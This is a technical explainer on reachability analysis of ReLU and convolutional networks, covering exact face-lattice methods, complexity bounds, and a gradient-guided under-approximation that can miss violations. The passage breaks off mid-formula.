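# Approximate neural network reachability by tracking only sensitive neurons

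## What reachability analysis computes and why exact answers are expensive

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes every output that the network can produce from a given set of inputs. It is mainly used for verification. If none of the possible outputs is forbidden, the network is safe on the whole input set, including inputs that were never tested. Exact analysis is possible for the most common kind of network, but the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) proposes an approximate method that follows every branch only at the neurons with the most influence on the output and keeps a single branch at the others. This method is much faster, but it can miss violations.

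### The network and the question

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a ReLU network, a layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs, z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants called biases. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each entry of z. A neuron is one entry together with its ReLU. It is active when the entry is positive, passing the value on unchanged, and inactive when the entry is negative, outputting zero.

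Convolutional networks, long the standard choice for images, have a few more kinds of layer. A convolution layer computes weighted sums over small patches of the image, using the same weights at every position. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales values using a mean and standard deviation that stay fixed after training. A fully connected layer computes weighted sums over all the values in the previous layer. These three layers are all affine maps, which have the form Wx + b. ReLU and max pooling layers take maxima instead. ReLU takes the maximum of each value and zero, and max pooling replaces each small window of values, usually two by two, with the largest one. The analysis therefore only has to handle two operations, the affine map and the maximum.

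The running example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. The network outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a plane, and each of the three colour values c of one pixel can vary between c − ε and c + ε while the rest of the image stays fixed. The input set X is then a three-dimensional box with eight corners and infinitely many points inside.

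The reachable set of an input set X is R(X) = {N(x) : x ∈ X}, where N(x) is the network's output on input x. The set of values that can occur after an intermediate layer is also called a reachable set. Verification means checking whether R(X) ⊆ Y, where Y is the set of allowed outputs, here those in which "plane" has the highest score. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a violation, here a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. Testing many points in the box may find a violation, but no finite number of tests can rule one out. Checking the eight corners is not enough either, because the scores do not vary linearly across the box.

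### How a set breaks into pieces

Affine layers cause no trouble. The box is a polytope: it consists of all weighted averages of finitely many corner points, its vertices. An affine map sends a weighted average of vertices to the same weighted average of the mapped vertices,

W(Σ λᵢvᵢ) + b = Σ λᵢ(Wvᵢ + b),

because the weights λᵢ add up to one. The image of a polytope is therefore again a single polytope, and computing it means moving the vertices and nothing else. A box with eight corners still has at most eight after a convolution layer with thousands of outputs.

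ReLU layers are different, as a layer with two neurons is enough to show. Suppose the weighted sums (x₁, x₂) that arrive at the two ReLUs fill the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The first neuron switches on or off along the line x₁ = 0, and the triangle lies on both sides of that line, so exact analysis cuts it there. The part with positive x₁ stays as it is. In the other part the ReLU sets x₁ to zero, which flattens that part onto the line. The second neuron then does the same to both parts along x₂ = 0, and there are four pieces:

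| Active neurons | What becomes of the piece |
|---|---|
| both | stays the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| only the first | flattens to the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| only the second | flattens to the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| neither | shrinks to the point (0, 0) |

The output is a small triangle with a spike along each axis. No single polytope describes it, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are reachable but their midpoint, (1, 1), is not. An exact method therefore has to store a list of pieces. Yang and colleagues store each piece with its face lattice, which records all its faces and which face contains which. This is a better way to store the pieces, but it does not reduce their number.

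A neuron is unstable when its weighted sum is positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others, and only unstable neurons split the set. If the whole triangle had positive x₁, for example, the first neuron would pass every point unchanged and cause no split. Larger input sets tend to make more neurons unstable, so the number of pieces grows with ε.

Each piece then goes through the next affine layer, and the next ReLU layer may cut it again. At the end, each output piece corresponds to one linear region, a part of the input box on which the whole network acts as a single affine function. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* that the number of output sets an exact method computes equals the number of linear regions.

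The term "linear region" has no single agreed definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions in common use that are not equivalent. For one small network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, the count is 3, 4, 5 or 7, depending on the definition. The splitting procedure in effect counts activation patterns, the combinations of active and inactive neurons that occur on a part of the box with positive volume. It stores neighbouring pieces separately even when they have the same affine function.

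### How many pieces there can be

Each unstable neuron can at most double the number of pieces, so a layer of n neurons splits one set into at most 2ⁿ pieces. For max pooling with n two-by-two windows, Yang and colleagues give the bound 2³ⁿ, which corresponds to finding the largest of four values in each window with three comparisons, each of which may split the set in two.

With 100 neurons, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, but this greatly overestimates the number of pieces when the input set has few dimensions. In the first layer, each neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the d input variables that are free to vary. It equals zero on a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. The n hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, and these cells are the pieces. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven cells, rather than 2³ = 8, because some combination of sides never occurs.

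The general count follows from adding hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane creates one extra cell for every part into which the earlier ones divide it, and counting those parts is the same problem in one dimension less. The maximum r(n, d) therefore satisfies

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1),

and the solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The result goes back to a 1975 theorem of Thomas Zaslavsky. Pascanu and colleagues (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, used it to count the regions of networks with one hidden layer, and Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, note that an arrangement reaches the maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, that is, without parallels or other special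 alignments.

For the one-pixel box, d = 3, so a first layer of 100 neurons yields at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 pieces, which a computer can handle. The bound grows with d and reaches 2ⁿ once d is at least n. If all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image could vary, a 100-neuron layer would yield about 10³⁰ pieces in the worst case. Restricting the variation to one pixel, or a few, is a large part of what makes exact analysis feasible.

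The number of possible pieces also grows quickly with depth. Each piece that leaves the first layer can meet up to n new hyperplanes in the second, so the bounds for the two layers multiply. Two layers of 100 neurons allow up to 166,751², or about 28 billion, pieces from a three-dimensional box. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) on the number of linear regions of a network with ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 of them hidden) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. A real network on a small box usually has far fewer pieces than these bounds allow, because many of its neurons are stable.

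### Why a clever algorithm does not remove the cost

In the worst case, there is probably no way to answer the verification question without listing the regions, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in the set makes a ReLU network produce an output with a forbidden property. A proposed violation is quick to check, but an algorithm that always decided quickly whether one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

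Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated the result in *Reluplex*, along with an early verification algorithm. Their proof did not show that a violating input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits, and a component meant to force certain inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Their argument also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing among activation patterns. Once the active ReLUs are specified, the network becomes affine and a linear program settles the question in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

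The problem can be hard even when the input has few dimensions. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for networks with one input variable if depth is unlimited. They also show that simply enumerating the linear regions is essentially the best possible algorithm in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that logical satisfiability problems take exponential time.

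Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examined whether exact verification is hard only for networks with precisely aligned weights. The analysis adds a little random noise to every weight and bias of an adversarially chosen network. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such noisy networks. The theorem still concerns networks that were adversarially chosen before the noise was added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

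In practice, exact verification often takes less computation than the worst case, at least for networks of moderate size. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Naive case analysis would face 2³⁰⁰ cases, but their algorithm could leave many of the ReLUs unsplit. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, also combines fast approximate bounds with selective splitting (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Exact verification can therefore be practical, but the worst case still means that any method that is fast on every network must sometimes give no answer or a wrong one.

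### What an approximate answer can establish

An approximate method replaces the reachable set with a simpler set, and it matters which kind of error the method allows. An over-approximation contains every reachable output and may include unreachable ones, while an under-approximation contains only reachable outputs and may miss some.

The two-neuron layer shows both kinds of error. The smallest polytope containing its output is the large triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is an over-approximation. If outputs with both values above 0.8 are forbidden, the large triangle contains forbidden points such as (1, 1), but no input produces any of them, so the apparent violation is spurious. A method that keeps only the piece on which both neurons are active gives an under-approximation, in which the first value never exceeds 1. If outputs with a first value above 1.5 are forbidden,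 this method finds no violation, even though the layer maps the corner (2, −1) of the original triangle to the forbidden output (2, 0).

| Computed set | Contains a forbidden output | Contains no forbidden output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reachable set | real violation | proof of safety |
| Over-approximation | unknown | proof of safety |
| Under-approximation | real violation | unknown |

When an over-approximation returns "unknown", the user cannot tell whether the network or the approximation error is at fault. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this the unknown dilemma in *UR4NNV*. They address it by searching for violations with under-approximations. A violation found this way proves that the property fails, but finding none leaves the question open. Many tools therefore use more than one approach. The verifier NNV, in its 2025 competition entry, first looks for violations by running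 the network on sample inputs, then tries over-approximations of increasing precision, and uses exact analysis when it can.

Under the competition's scoring, a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or violation, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce the input that causes it, which the organisers then run through the network. A claim of safety can't be checked this simply because it covers infinitely many inputs.

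Authors use the word "sound" in two senses, which causes confusion. In most verification papers, a method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. Yang and colleagues used this sense in 2020 when they wrote that over-approximation methods guarantee soundness but not completeness, where completeness means that the method always reaches a definite answer. In their 2021 paper, they describe their own shortcut as a "sound, under-approximation technique", meaning that every output the method reports is reachable. Liang and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They class over-approximation methods as "sound and incomplete", but their own "soundness guarantee" is a theorem that the computed set is an under-approximation.

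A run of the 2021 shortcut that finds no violations does not prove safety, though a reader who assumes the usual standard of soundness will think it does. A tool built on an under-approximation can meet that standard only by answering "unknown" whenever it finds no violation.

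## Computing exact reachable sets with face lattices

Exact analysis must map every piece of the reachable set through each affine layer and identify which neurons split it. Both tasks take little computation if the pieces are stored as face lattices and only a few input values vary.

### Why earlier polytope methods were slow

A computer can store a polytope as a list of vertices or as a list of linear inequalities that all its points satisfy. A cube has eight vertices and six inequalities, one for each side. Affine layers are easy to apply to vertices, because the computer only has to multiply each vertex by W and add b. Cutting is easier with inequalities, because keeping the part of the cube with x₁ ≥ 0 takes one more inequality. With vertices alone, the computer has to find the new vertices where the hyperplane x₁ = 0 crosses an edge, and the list does not show which pairs of vertices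 share an edge.

Affine layers and cuts alternate in a network, so a method that uses the best form for each has to convert repeatedly between the two forms. Conversion can turn a short list into a very long one. For example, a d-dimensional box has 2d inequalities but 2ᵈ vertices. The number of cases is also a problem. In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) wrote the output of a layer of n ReLUs as a union over all 2ⁿ sign combinations. A practical method needs a quick way to tell which of these combinations occur.

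Star sets, which Tran and colleagues at Vanderbilt University applied to neural networks in 2019, avoid the conversion. A star set describes a polytope as the affine image of a set of coefficients that obey linear inequalities. According to the slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, an affine layer then takes one matrix product and a cut adds one inequality. Checking whether a neuron is unstable takes more work, because it requires solving two linear programs to find the smallest and largest weighted sums that the set allows. With 1,000 pieces and a layer of 1,000 neurons, this can require two million linear programs.

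In 2020, Yang and colleagues called finding these intersections one of the primary challenges for polytope methods. They kept the vertices because a linear function on a polytope takes its smallest and largest values at vertices, so no optimisation is needed. They also recorded how the vertices are connected.

### What the face lattice stores

A supporting hyperplane touches a polytope and has all of it on one side, and the points where they touch form a face. A tetrahedron standing on a table usually touches it in a triangle, but it could also balance on an edge or a vertex. The tetrahedron has 15 faces: four vertices, six edges, four triangles and the tetrahedron itself.

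The face lattice arranges these faces in levels by dimension and links each face to the faces it contains one level down. If the vertices are numbered 1 to 4, triangle 234 links to edges 23, 24 and 34, and edge 24 links to vertices 2 and 4.

Yang and colleagues write a polytope as a pair S = ⟨L, V⟩, where L is the lattice and V holds the coordinates of the vertices. An affine layer changes only the coordinates:

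L′ = L,  V′ = WV + b.

### How a hyperplane splits a polytope

A neuron switches along the hyperplane where its weighted sum is zero. Each vertex of the polytope is positive, negative or zero according to the value of that sum there. The hyperplane cuts the polytope in two exactly when at least one vertex is positive and at least one is negative. If no vertex is negative, no weighted average of vertices can be negative either, so the whole polytope lies on one side. In a ReLU layer this test takes almost no extra computation, because the preceding affine layer has already computed every neuron's weighted sum at every vertex and only the signs need to be checked.

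When there is a cut, the method splits the set in four steps. Suppose a plane cuts the tetrahedron so that vertex 1 is positive and vertices 2, 3 and 4 are negative.

1. The method finds the faces that the plane crosses. It starts with the edges that have one positive and one negative end, here 12, 13 and 14. It then follows the links upwards to the triangles 123, 124 and 134 and to the tetrahedron itself. Lemma 1 justifies this climb: a hyperplane that meets a face also meets every larger face that contains it, because the points where they meet belong to the larger face too.

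2. It builds the cut surface. Each crossed face meets the plane in a new face of one dimension less, so the three edges give three new vertices, the three triangles give three new edges, and the tetrahedron gives one new triangle. If the weighted sum is p at a positive vertex v and −q at a negative vertex w, the new vertex between them is (qv + pw)/(p + q). By Lemma 2, if one crossed face contains another, its intersection with the plane contains the other's intersection. The method can therefore copy the links between the new faces from the old lattice.

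3. It sorts the old faces by their vertices. Faces with a positive vertex go to the positive piece and faces with a negative vertex go to the negative piece. A crossed face goes to both, and each piece keeps its own part of it.

4. It adds the new faces from the cut surface to both pieces.

The face counts come out as follows:

| | Vertices | Edges | Two-dimensional faces | Whole body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
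| Original tetrahedron | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Faces the plane crosses | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| New faces on the plane | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Positive piece | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Negative piece | 6 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 21 |

The positive piece is a smaller tetrahedron. The negative piece is what remains of the original after losing a corner.

These steps are incomplete when the hyperplane passes through existing vertices. If a line cuts a square along its diagonal, two corners are zero, one is positive and one is negative. No edge has ends of opposite sign, so a search that starts from such edges finds nothing to cut. Convolutional networks routinely produce similar cases. After a ReLU layer, a piece can have corners where two values in the same pooling window are both zero, and the hyperplane comparing those values passes through these corners. An implementation therefore has to include zero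 vertices in the cut surface. Lemma 1 still applies, since a vertex is also a face.

### ReLU and max pooling layers

After a split at neuron k of a ReLU layer, the method sets the k-th coordinate of every vertex in the negative piece to zero. This is an affine map, so the lattice again stays the same.

Yang and colleagues process the neurons of a layer recursively. For each piece, their algorithm lists the neurons that cut it and sets to zero the coordinates of neurons that are negative on the whole piece. It then splits the piece at one of the listed neurons and repeats the procedure on both halves with the rest of the list. A neuron that does not cut a piece cannot cut any part of it, so the algorithm never has to check that neuron again on those parts within the layer. The pieces are independent, so many processors can share the work.

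The input to the earlier two-neuron layer was a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The line x₁ = 0 crosses two of its edges, at (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the negative piece is a quadrilateral with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). Setting x₁ to zero moves these corners to (0, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 2), which flattens the quadrilateral into a segment. Two of the corners now coincide, and (0, 1) lies between the segment's endpoints. A segment has only three faces, but the method keeps all nine faces of the quadrilateral in the lattice.

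Keeping them is correct because the lattice also describes the linear region the piece came from. The network up to this point is affine on that region, so any hyperplane that cuts the flattened piece corresponds to one that cuts the region, and splitting the stored lattice splits both.

The values x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in a max pooling window form six pairs, each with a hyperplane xᵢ = xⱼ, but there are only four linear cases, one for each value that can be the largest. After cutting a set along x₁ = x₂, the method deletes the smaller of the two values from the vertices of each half, so later comparisons involve only values that could still be the largest.

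Up to four of the eight pieces that one window can produce can have x₄ as the largest value and differ only in the order of the other three. The points where x₄ is largest form a convex set, so a single piece could hold them all. Cutting directly into four pieces, one for each possible largest value, would lower the bound for n windows from 2³ⁿ, or 8ⁿ, to 4ⁿ. For ten windows, that is about a million pieces instead of a billion. With either method, the actual number is usually far lower because the input set has low dimension.

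### Tracing outputs back to inputs

Backtracking finds the inputs that produce a given part of the reachable set. For each vertex of a piece, the method also stores the input point it came from, which keeps the vertices of the piece matched one to one with those of its linear region. An affine layer moves the vertex but not the input point. When a split creates a new vertex partway along an edge, the method creates a new input point at the same fraction of the way along the matching edge of the region.

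Suppose that the triangle is the whole input set and that outputs with a first value above 1.5 are forbidden. Only one piece reaches that far, the one on which only the first neuron is active. Its vertices and their input points are:

| Input point | Output vertex |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The forbidden part of the output is the segment from (1.5, 0) to (2, 0), excluding (1.5, 0) itself. To trace it back, the method splits the piece where the first output value equals 1.5. The edge from (2, 0) to (1, 0) reaches this value halfway along, at the input point (1.5, −0.5). The edge from (2, 0) to (0, 0) reaches it a quarter of the way along, at the input point (1.5, −1). The unsafe inputs fill the triangle with corners (2, −1), (1.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1), except for the side where the first output value is exactly 1.5. Ordinary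 testing would at best have found individual points in this triangle.

For the image classifier, the analysis compares the score for "plane" with the other nine scores at each vertex of each output piece. If "plane" scores highest at every vertex, it scores highest on the whole piece. If another class scores higher at some vertex, the input point stored for that vertex is a misclassified image, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

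Backtracking can also help to correct a network. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2022), Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues compute all the unsafe output pieces together with their input regions. They then retrain the network to reduce the total distance from the unsafe vertices to the nearest safe outputs, and repeat the exact analysis until it finds no violation or the procedure reaches an iteration limit. They tested this on ACAS Xu, the family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues had tried Reluplex. They count 35 networks that violate at least one safety property. Other authors count 36, a difference that Yang and colleagues attribute to numerical rounding. Even an exact method can misjudge a borderline case when the computer rounds numbers.

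### Why the experiments change single pixels

The face lattice becomes impractical when many inputs can vary independently. In a d-dimensional box, each coordinate of a vertex takes either its lowest or its highest value, so there are 2ᵈ vertices. For a general face, each coordinate is at its lowest value, at its highest value or free, so there are 3ᵈ faces. These numbers describe the input set before the network has split it even once:

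| What varies | d | Vertices | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour pixel | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| The inputs of an ACAS Xu network | 5 | 32 | 243 |
| Two colour pixels | 6 | 64 | 729 |
| Four colour pixels | 12 | 4,096 | 531,441 |
| Ten colour pixels | 30 | about 10⁹ | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| A whole CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | about 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵ |

This is why the CIFAR-10 experiments with exact analysis vary the three colour values of a single pixel. The number of quantities that vary independently matters much more than the size of the image. A pixel of a large photograph also has three colour values. A uniform change in brightness affects every pixel but has only one degree of freedom, so the input set is a line segment with two vertices and three faces. The restriction to a few dimensions still excludes the more usual robustness question, in which every pixel may change slightly and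 independently of the others.

The limit comes from storing vertices and faces explicitly. The full CIFAR-10 box can be described with only 6,144 inequalities, and the linear regions inside it need not be much more complicated. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for almost all choices of weights, the linear regions of a fully connected ReLU network have on average at most 2d facets (faces of dimension d − 1), regardless of the network's depth or width. Star sets can therefore represent input sets that a face lattice cannot, but they still require linear programs, and the number of regions is still exponential.

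The same theorem helps to explain why the lattice works well for one pixel. In three dimensions, regions have at most six facets on average, and a bounded region with f facets has at most 2f − 4 vertices, so the average is at most eight vertices, the same number as the original box. The theorem covers regions in the whole input space, whereas the sides of the box add facets to the pieces at its edge. Even so, it suggests that pieces still have few vertices as the network gets deeper, and that the cost of analysing one pixel comes mainly from the number of pieces.

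Storing every piece separately also duplicates corners. Gaines and Bi's description implies that 2ᵈ regions meet at each point where d switching surfaces cross. With one pixel, eight pieces share each such corner, so it is stored eight times. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) proposes subdividing edges instead of whole regions, which removes much of this duplication. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) enumerates linear regions directly in the input space, so the reachable set grows region by region, whereas a layer-by-layer method has the complete set only at the end. Neither approach changes the number of regions that exact analysis has to visit.

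### From the first paper to Veritex

The face-lattice method came from Vanderbilt University, where Xiaodong Yang was a doctoral student and Taylor Johnson led the verification work. In their 2020 paper, Yang and colleagues applied it to feed-forward networks without convolution or pooling layers, including ACAS Xu. The method could already trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs.

Researchers from Toyota's North American research division then joined the project. In May 2021, *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) presented a more compact way to store a polytope, using a facet-vertex incidence matrix that records only which vertices lie on which facets. The 2021 preprint of *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* uses the example of a cube, whose matrix is a table of eight vertices against six facets.

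The matrix leaves out the faces of intermediate dimension, but they can be recovered from it. For instance, two vertices share an edge exactly when no third vertex lies on all the facets they share. The matrix is also more compact than the face lattice, and the difference grows with the dimension. A d-dimensional box needs a matrix with 2d × 2ᵈ entries, while its face lattice has 2d × 3ᵈ⁻¹ links. For four colour pixels (d = 12), that is about 98,000 entries against 4.3 million links. Both numbers grow exponentially, so whole images remain infeasible even with the matrix.

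The paper on convolutional networks followed in June 2021 and used the face lattice. It added the max pooling procedure and the fast approximation, whose relaxation factor sets the share of neurons the method splits fully. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems* (2022), brings together both ways of storing polytopes, the exact and approximate analyses, backtracking and repair.

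Much of this work is available in Veritex, an open-source Python tool that Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues presented in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper. For exact analysis, users can choose either the face lattice or the incidence matrix. A third representation, V-zono, gives over-approximations. The code also includes an example of the fast under-approximation on a CIFAR-10 network.

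Repeated exact analysis can require considerable time and memory, even for networks with five inputs. According to the instructions for reproducing the tool's published results, repairing 33 of the 35 unsafe ACAS Xu networks takes about 40 minutes on a machine with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. Repairing all 35 takes about 280 minutes, and the instructions specify a server with 384 gigabytes.

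## Selecting sensitive neurons and discarding the other branches

For most neurons, the approximate method of Yang and colleagues limits the number of pieces by deleting one of the two that a cut produces. Otherwise it uses the same lattice, affine maps and cuts as the exact method. The outputs it finds therefore depend on for which neurons it keeps both pieces and which piece it keeps for the rest.

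### The algorithm

The method handles each ReLU layer in four steps.

1. It scores every neuron by |∂y/∂z|, the absolute gradient of a target output y with respect to the neuron's weighted sum z. The gradient is the rate at which y changes when z changes slightly and the layer's other weighted sums stay fixed.

2. It ranks the neurons by score and selects the top share, which the relaxation factor sets. In a layer of 100 neurons, a factor of 0.1 selects ten.

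3. At the selected neurons, which are the sensitive ones, it splits every piece that the neuron's hyperplane cuts and keeps both halves, as exact analysis does.

4. At every other neuron it makes the same cut but keeps only the half with more vertices.

The surviving pieces then go on to the next layer. A neuron that does not cut a piece requires no choice. The scores take little time to compute because backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, gives them for all the neurons in the network in one backward pass.

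The two-neuron layer from the earlier sections shows the effect. Its input set is the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and exact analysis produces four pieces. Suppose the method selects only the first neuron. The cut along x₁ = 0 gives a triangle on the active side and a quadrilateral on the inactive side, and both survive. The second neuron then cuts each of them along x₂ = 0:

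- The triangle breaks into a quadrilateral, on which the second neuron is inactive, and a smaller triangle, on which both neurons are active. The method keeps the quadrilateral, which becomes the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
- The quadrilateral breaks into two quadrilaterals, so the vertex counts are equal. Depending on how the program breaks ties, the result is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) or the single point (0, 0).

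The method keeps two of the four pieces. They include the output (2, 0), so the method finds the violation if outputs with a first value above 1.5 are forbidden. But it has deleted the only piece on which both output values are positive, so it would miss the violation at (0.4, 0.4) if outputs with both values above 0.3 were forbidden.

The order of the neurons can also matter. If the method handled the second neuron first, it would compare vertices once for the whole triangle and keep the part with negative x₂, which has four vertices to the other part's three. The segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) could then never appear. Splitting at the sensitive neurons first takes more cuts but lets the method choose separately on each piece.

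Every piece that remains at the end is one that exact analysis would have produced. The method never merges pieces or replaces them with simpler shapes, so all the outputs it reports are reachable. Backtracking works as before.

The saving can be very large. Within a layer, the pieces that survive from one set all differ in which sensitive neurons are active, so the earlier bound on hyperplane cells applies with the number of sensitive neurons in place of n. For the one-pixel box and a first layer of 100 neurons, a factor of 0.1 allows at most

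r(10, 3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176

pieces, compared with 166,751 for exact analysis. Two such layers allow at most 176², or 30,976, compared with about 28 billion. With a factor of 0, a single piece passes through the entire network.

### Two meanings of "relaxation factor"

A relaxation factor of 1.0 makes every neuron sensitive and gives the exact result. Yang and colleagues illustrate smaller values on a toy network with two neurons in each hidden layer, an input of x = 0 ± 0.5 and a factor of 0.67. Multiplying 0.67 by two neurons gives 1.34, which a program has to round. Rounding down leaves one sensitive neuron per layer, while rounding up leaves two and gives the exact result again. In a layer this small, the factor has only three distinct settings.

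The term "relaxation factor" has a different meaning in NNV, a verifier from the same research group. Tran, Pal and colleagues, including Yang and Johnson, introduced it in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021), where it controls what percentage of the linear programs the tool solves when it builds a reachable set. The scale also runs in the opposite direction. According to NNV's tutorial *Semantic Segmentation*, 0 is precise and 1 is fast.

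If a user confuses the two scales and sets the factor too high in NNV, the answer "unknown" becomes more likely, but this does not hide a violation because the relaxed sets still contain every reachable output. The method of Yang and colleagues can delete the piece that contains the violation if the same confusion leads the user to set its factor too low.

### What the vertex count measures

The number of vertices is a quick proxy for the size of a piece. The lattice already lists the vertices, whereas computing a polytope's volume takes much more work as the dimension grows. A piece also has zero volume once a ReLU has flattened it, so a program would have to measure the matching linear region in the input set instead. The vertex count can be taken from the piece itself, because its stored vertices match those of the region one to one.

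Suppose a hyperplane crosses c edges of a polytope and leaves p of its vertices on the positive side and q on the negative side. Each crossed edge adds one new vertex to both pieces, so the pieces have p + c and q + c vertices. Comparing these totals is the same as comparing p and q, so the method keeps the side with more of the original vertices. It could choose that side from the vertices' signs alone, before building either piece.

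For the first cut of a box, the rule works fairly well. A box is symmetric about its centre, and the weighted sum is an affine function, so its values at two opposite vertices v and v′ average to its value at the centre m:

z(v) + z(v′) = 2z(m).

If z(m) is positive, at least one vertex of every opposite pair is positive, so there are at least as many positive vertices as negative ones. The positive side also has at least half the volume, because reflecting the negative side through the centre places it inside the positive side. The rule keeps the larger piece unless the counts are equal.

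The two branches often have the same number of vertices, though. Cutting a three-dimensional box parallel to one of its faces always gives two smaller boxes with eight vertices each, even if one has 99% of the volume. A program that breaks ties arbitrarily could keep the smaller box and discard the larger one.

After the first cut, the pieces are usually no longer symmetric, and the rule can keep the smaller one. In the tetrahedron from the previous section, the plane separated vertex 1 from the other three, leaving a corner piece with four vertices and a remainder with six. If the plane is parallel to the opposite face and lies nine tenths of the way from vertex 1 to that face, the corner piece has 0.9³, or 73%, of the volume, but the rule keeps the remainder, which has 27%.

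Even when the rule keeps the larger piece, which covers more of the input set, the violation may be in the smaller one, because an unsafe region can be small and lie in a corner.

### Max pooling

Max pooling layers need separate treatment because a pooling window has no neuron that switches on or off. The closest counterpart to dropping a ReLU branch is to keep only one piece after each comparison of two values. Three comparisons leave one piece per window instead of up to eight, and the same value is largest throughout that piece.

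Gradients are less helpful for choosing among the values in a window. At any given input, the window passes on only its largest value, so the gradient of the network's output with respect to the other three is zero, even though one of them may be the largest elsewhere in the input set. The gradient with respect to the window's output avoids this problem and could rank whole windows by their influence on the network's output. However, it does not show which value will be largest, or whether that changes within the set.

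Keeping one piece per comparison can also eliminate the value that is largest most often. Suppose x₁ is the largest of three values on 40% of the set, x₂ on 35% and x₃ on 25%, and x₂ exceeds x₁ wherever x₃ is largest. Then x₂ exceeds x₁ on 60% of the set, so a method that compares these two first and keeps only the larger piece eliminates x₁.

### What the gradient leaves out

The ranking in ReLU layers has a more serious weakness, which follows from the chain rule. A neuron's weighted sum z affects the network only through its output h = max(0, z), so

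∂y/∂z = ∂y/∂h if z > 0, and ∂y/∂z = 0 if z < 0.

A neuron that is inactive at the input where the program takes the gradient therefore gets a score of zero, even though it may be unstable and could strongly affect y when active.

Zero scores also leave much of the ranking undecided. If 60 of a layer's 100 neurons are inactive at the chosen input, at most 40 have a score above zero. Raising the relaxation factor from 0.4 to 0.6 then adds 20 of the neurons tied at zero, whose order may depend only on how the program stores them.

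The vertex rule can make this worse. Suppose the program takes the gradient at the centre of the box (the original photograph in the image example). A first-layer neuron that is inactive there gets the lowest score, so the method is unlikely to split it fully. If that neuron is the first to cut the box, the vertex rule keeps the side that contains the centre, except in a tie. The neuron is inactive on that side, so the method discards every input that would activate it.

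Ranking by |∂y/∂h|, the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, removes the automatic zero for the neuron itself. It does not remove the dependence on later layers. For a fully connected network with L hidden layers, the gradient with respect to the weighted sums of layer l is

Dₗ Wₗ₊₁ᵀ Dₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₂ᵀ ⋯ W_Lᵀ D_L w,

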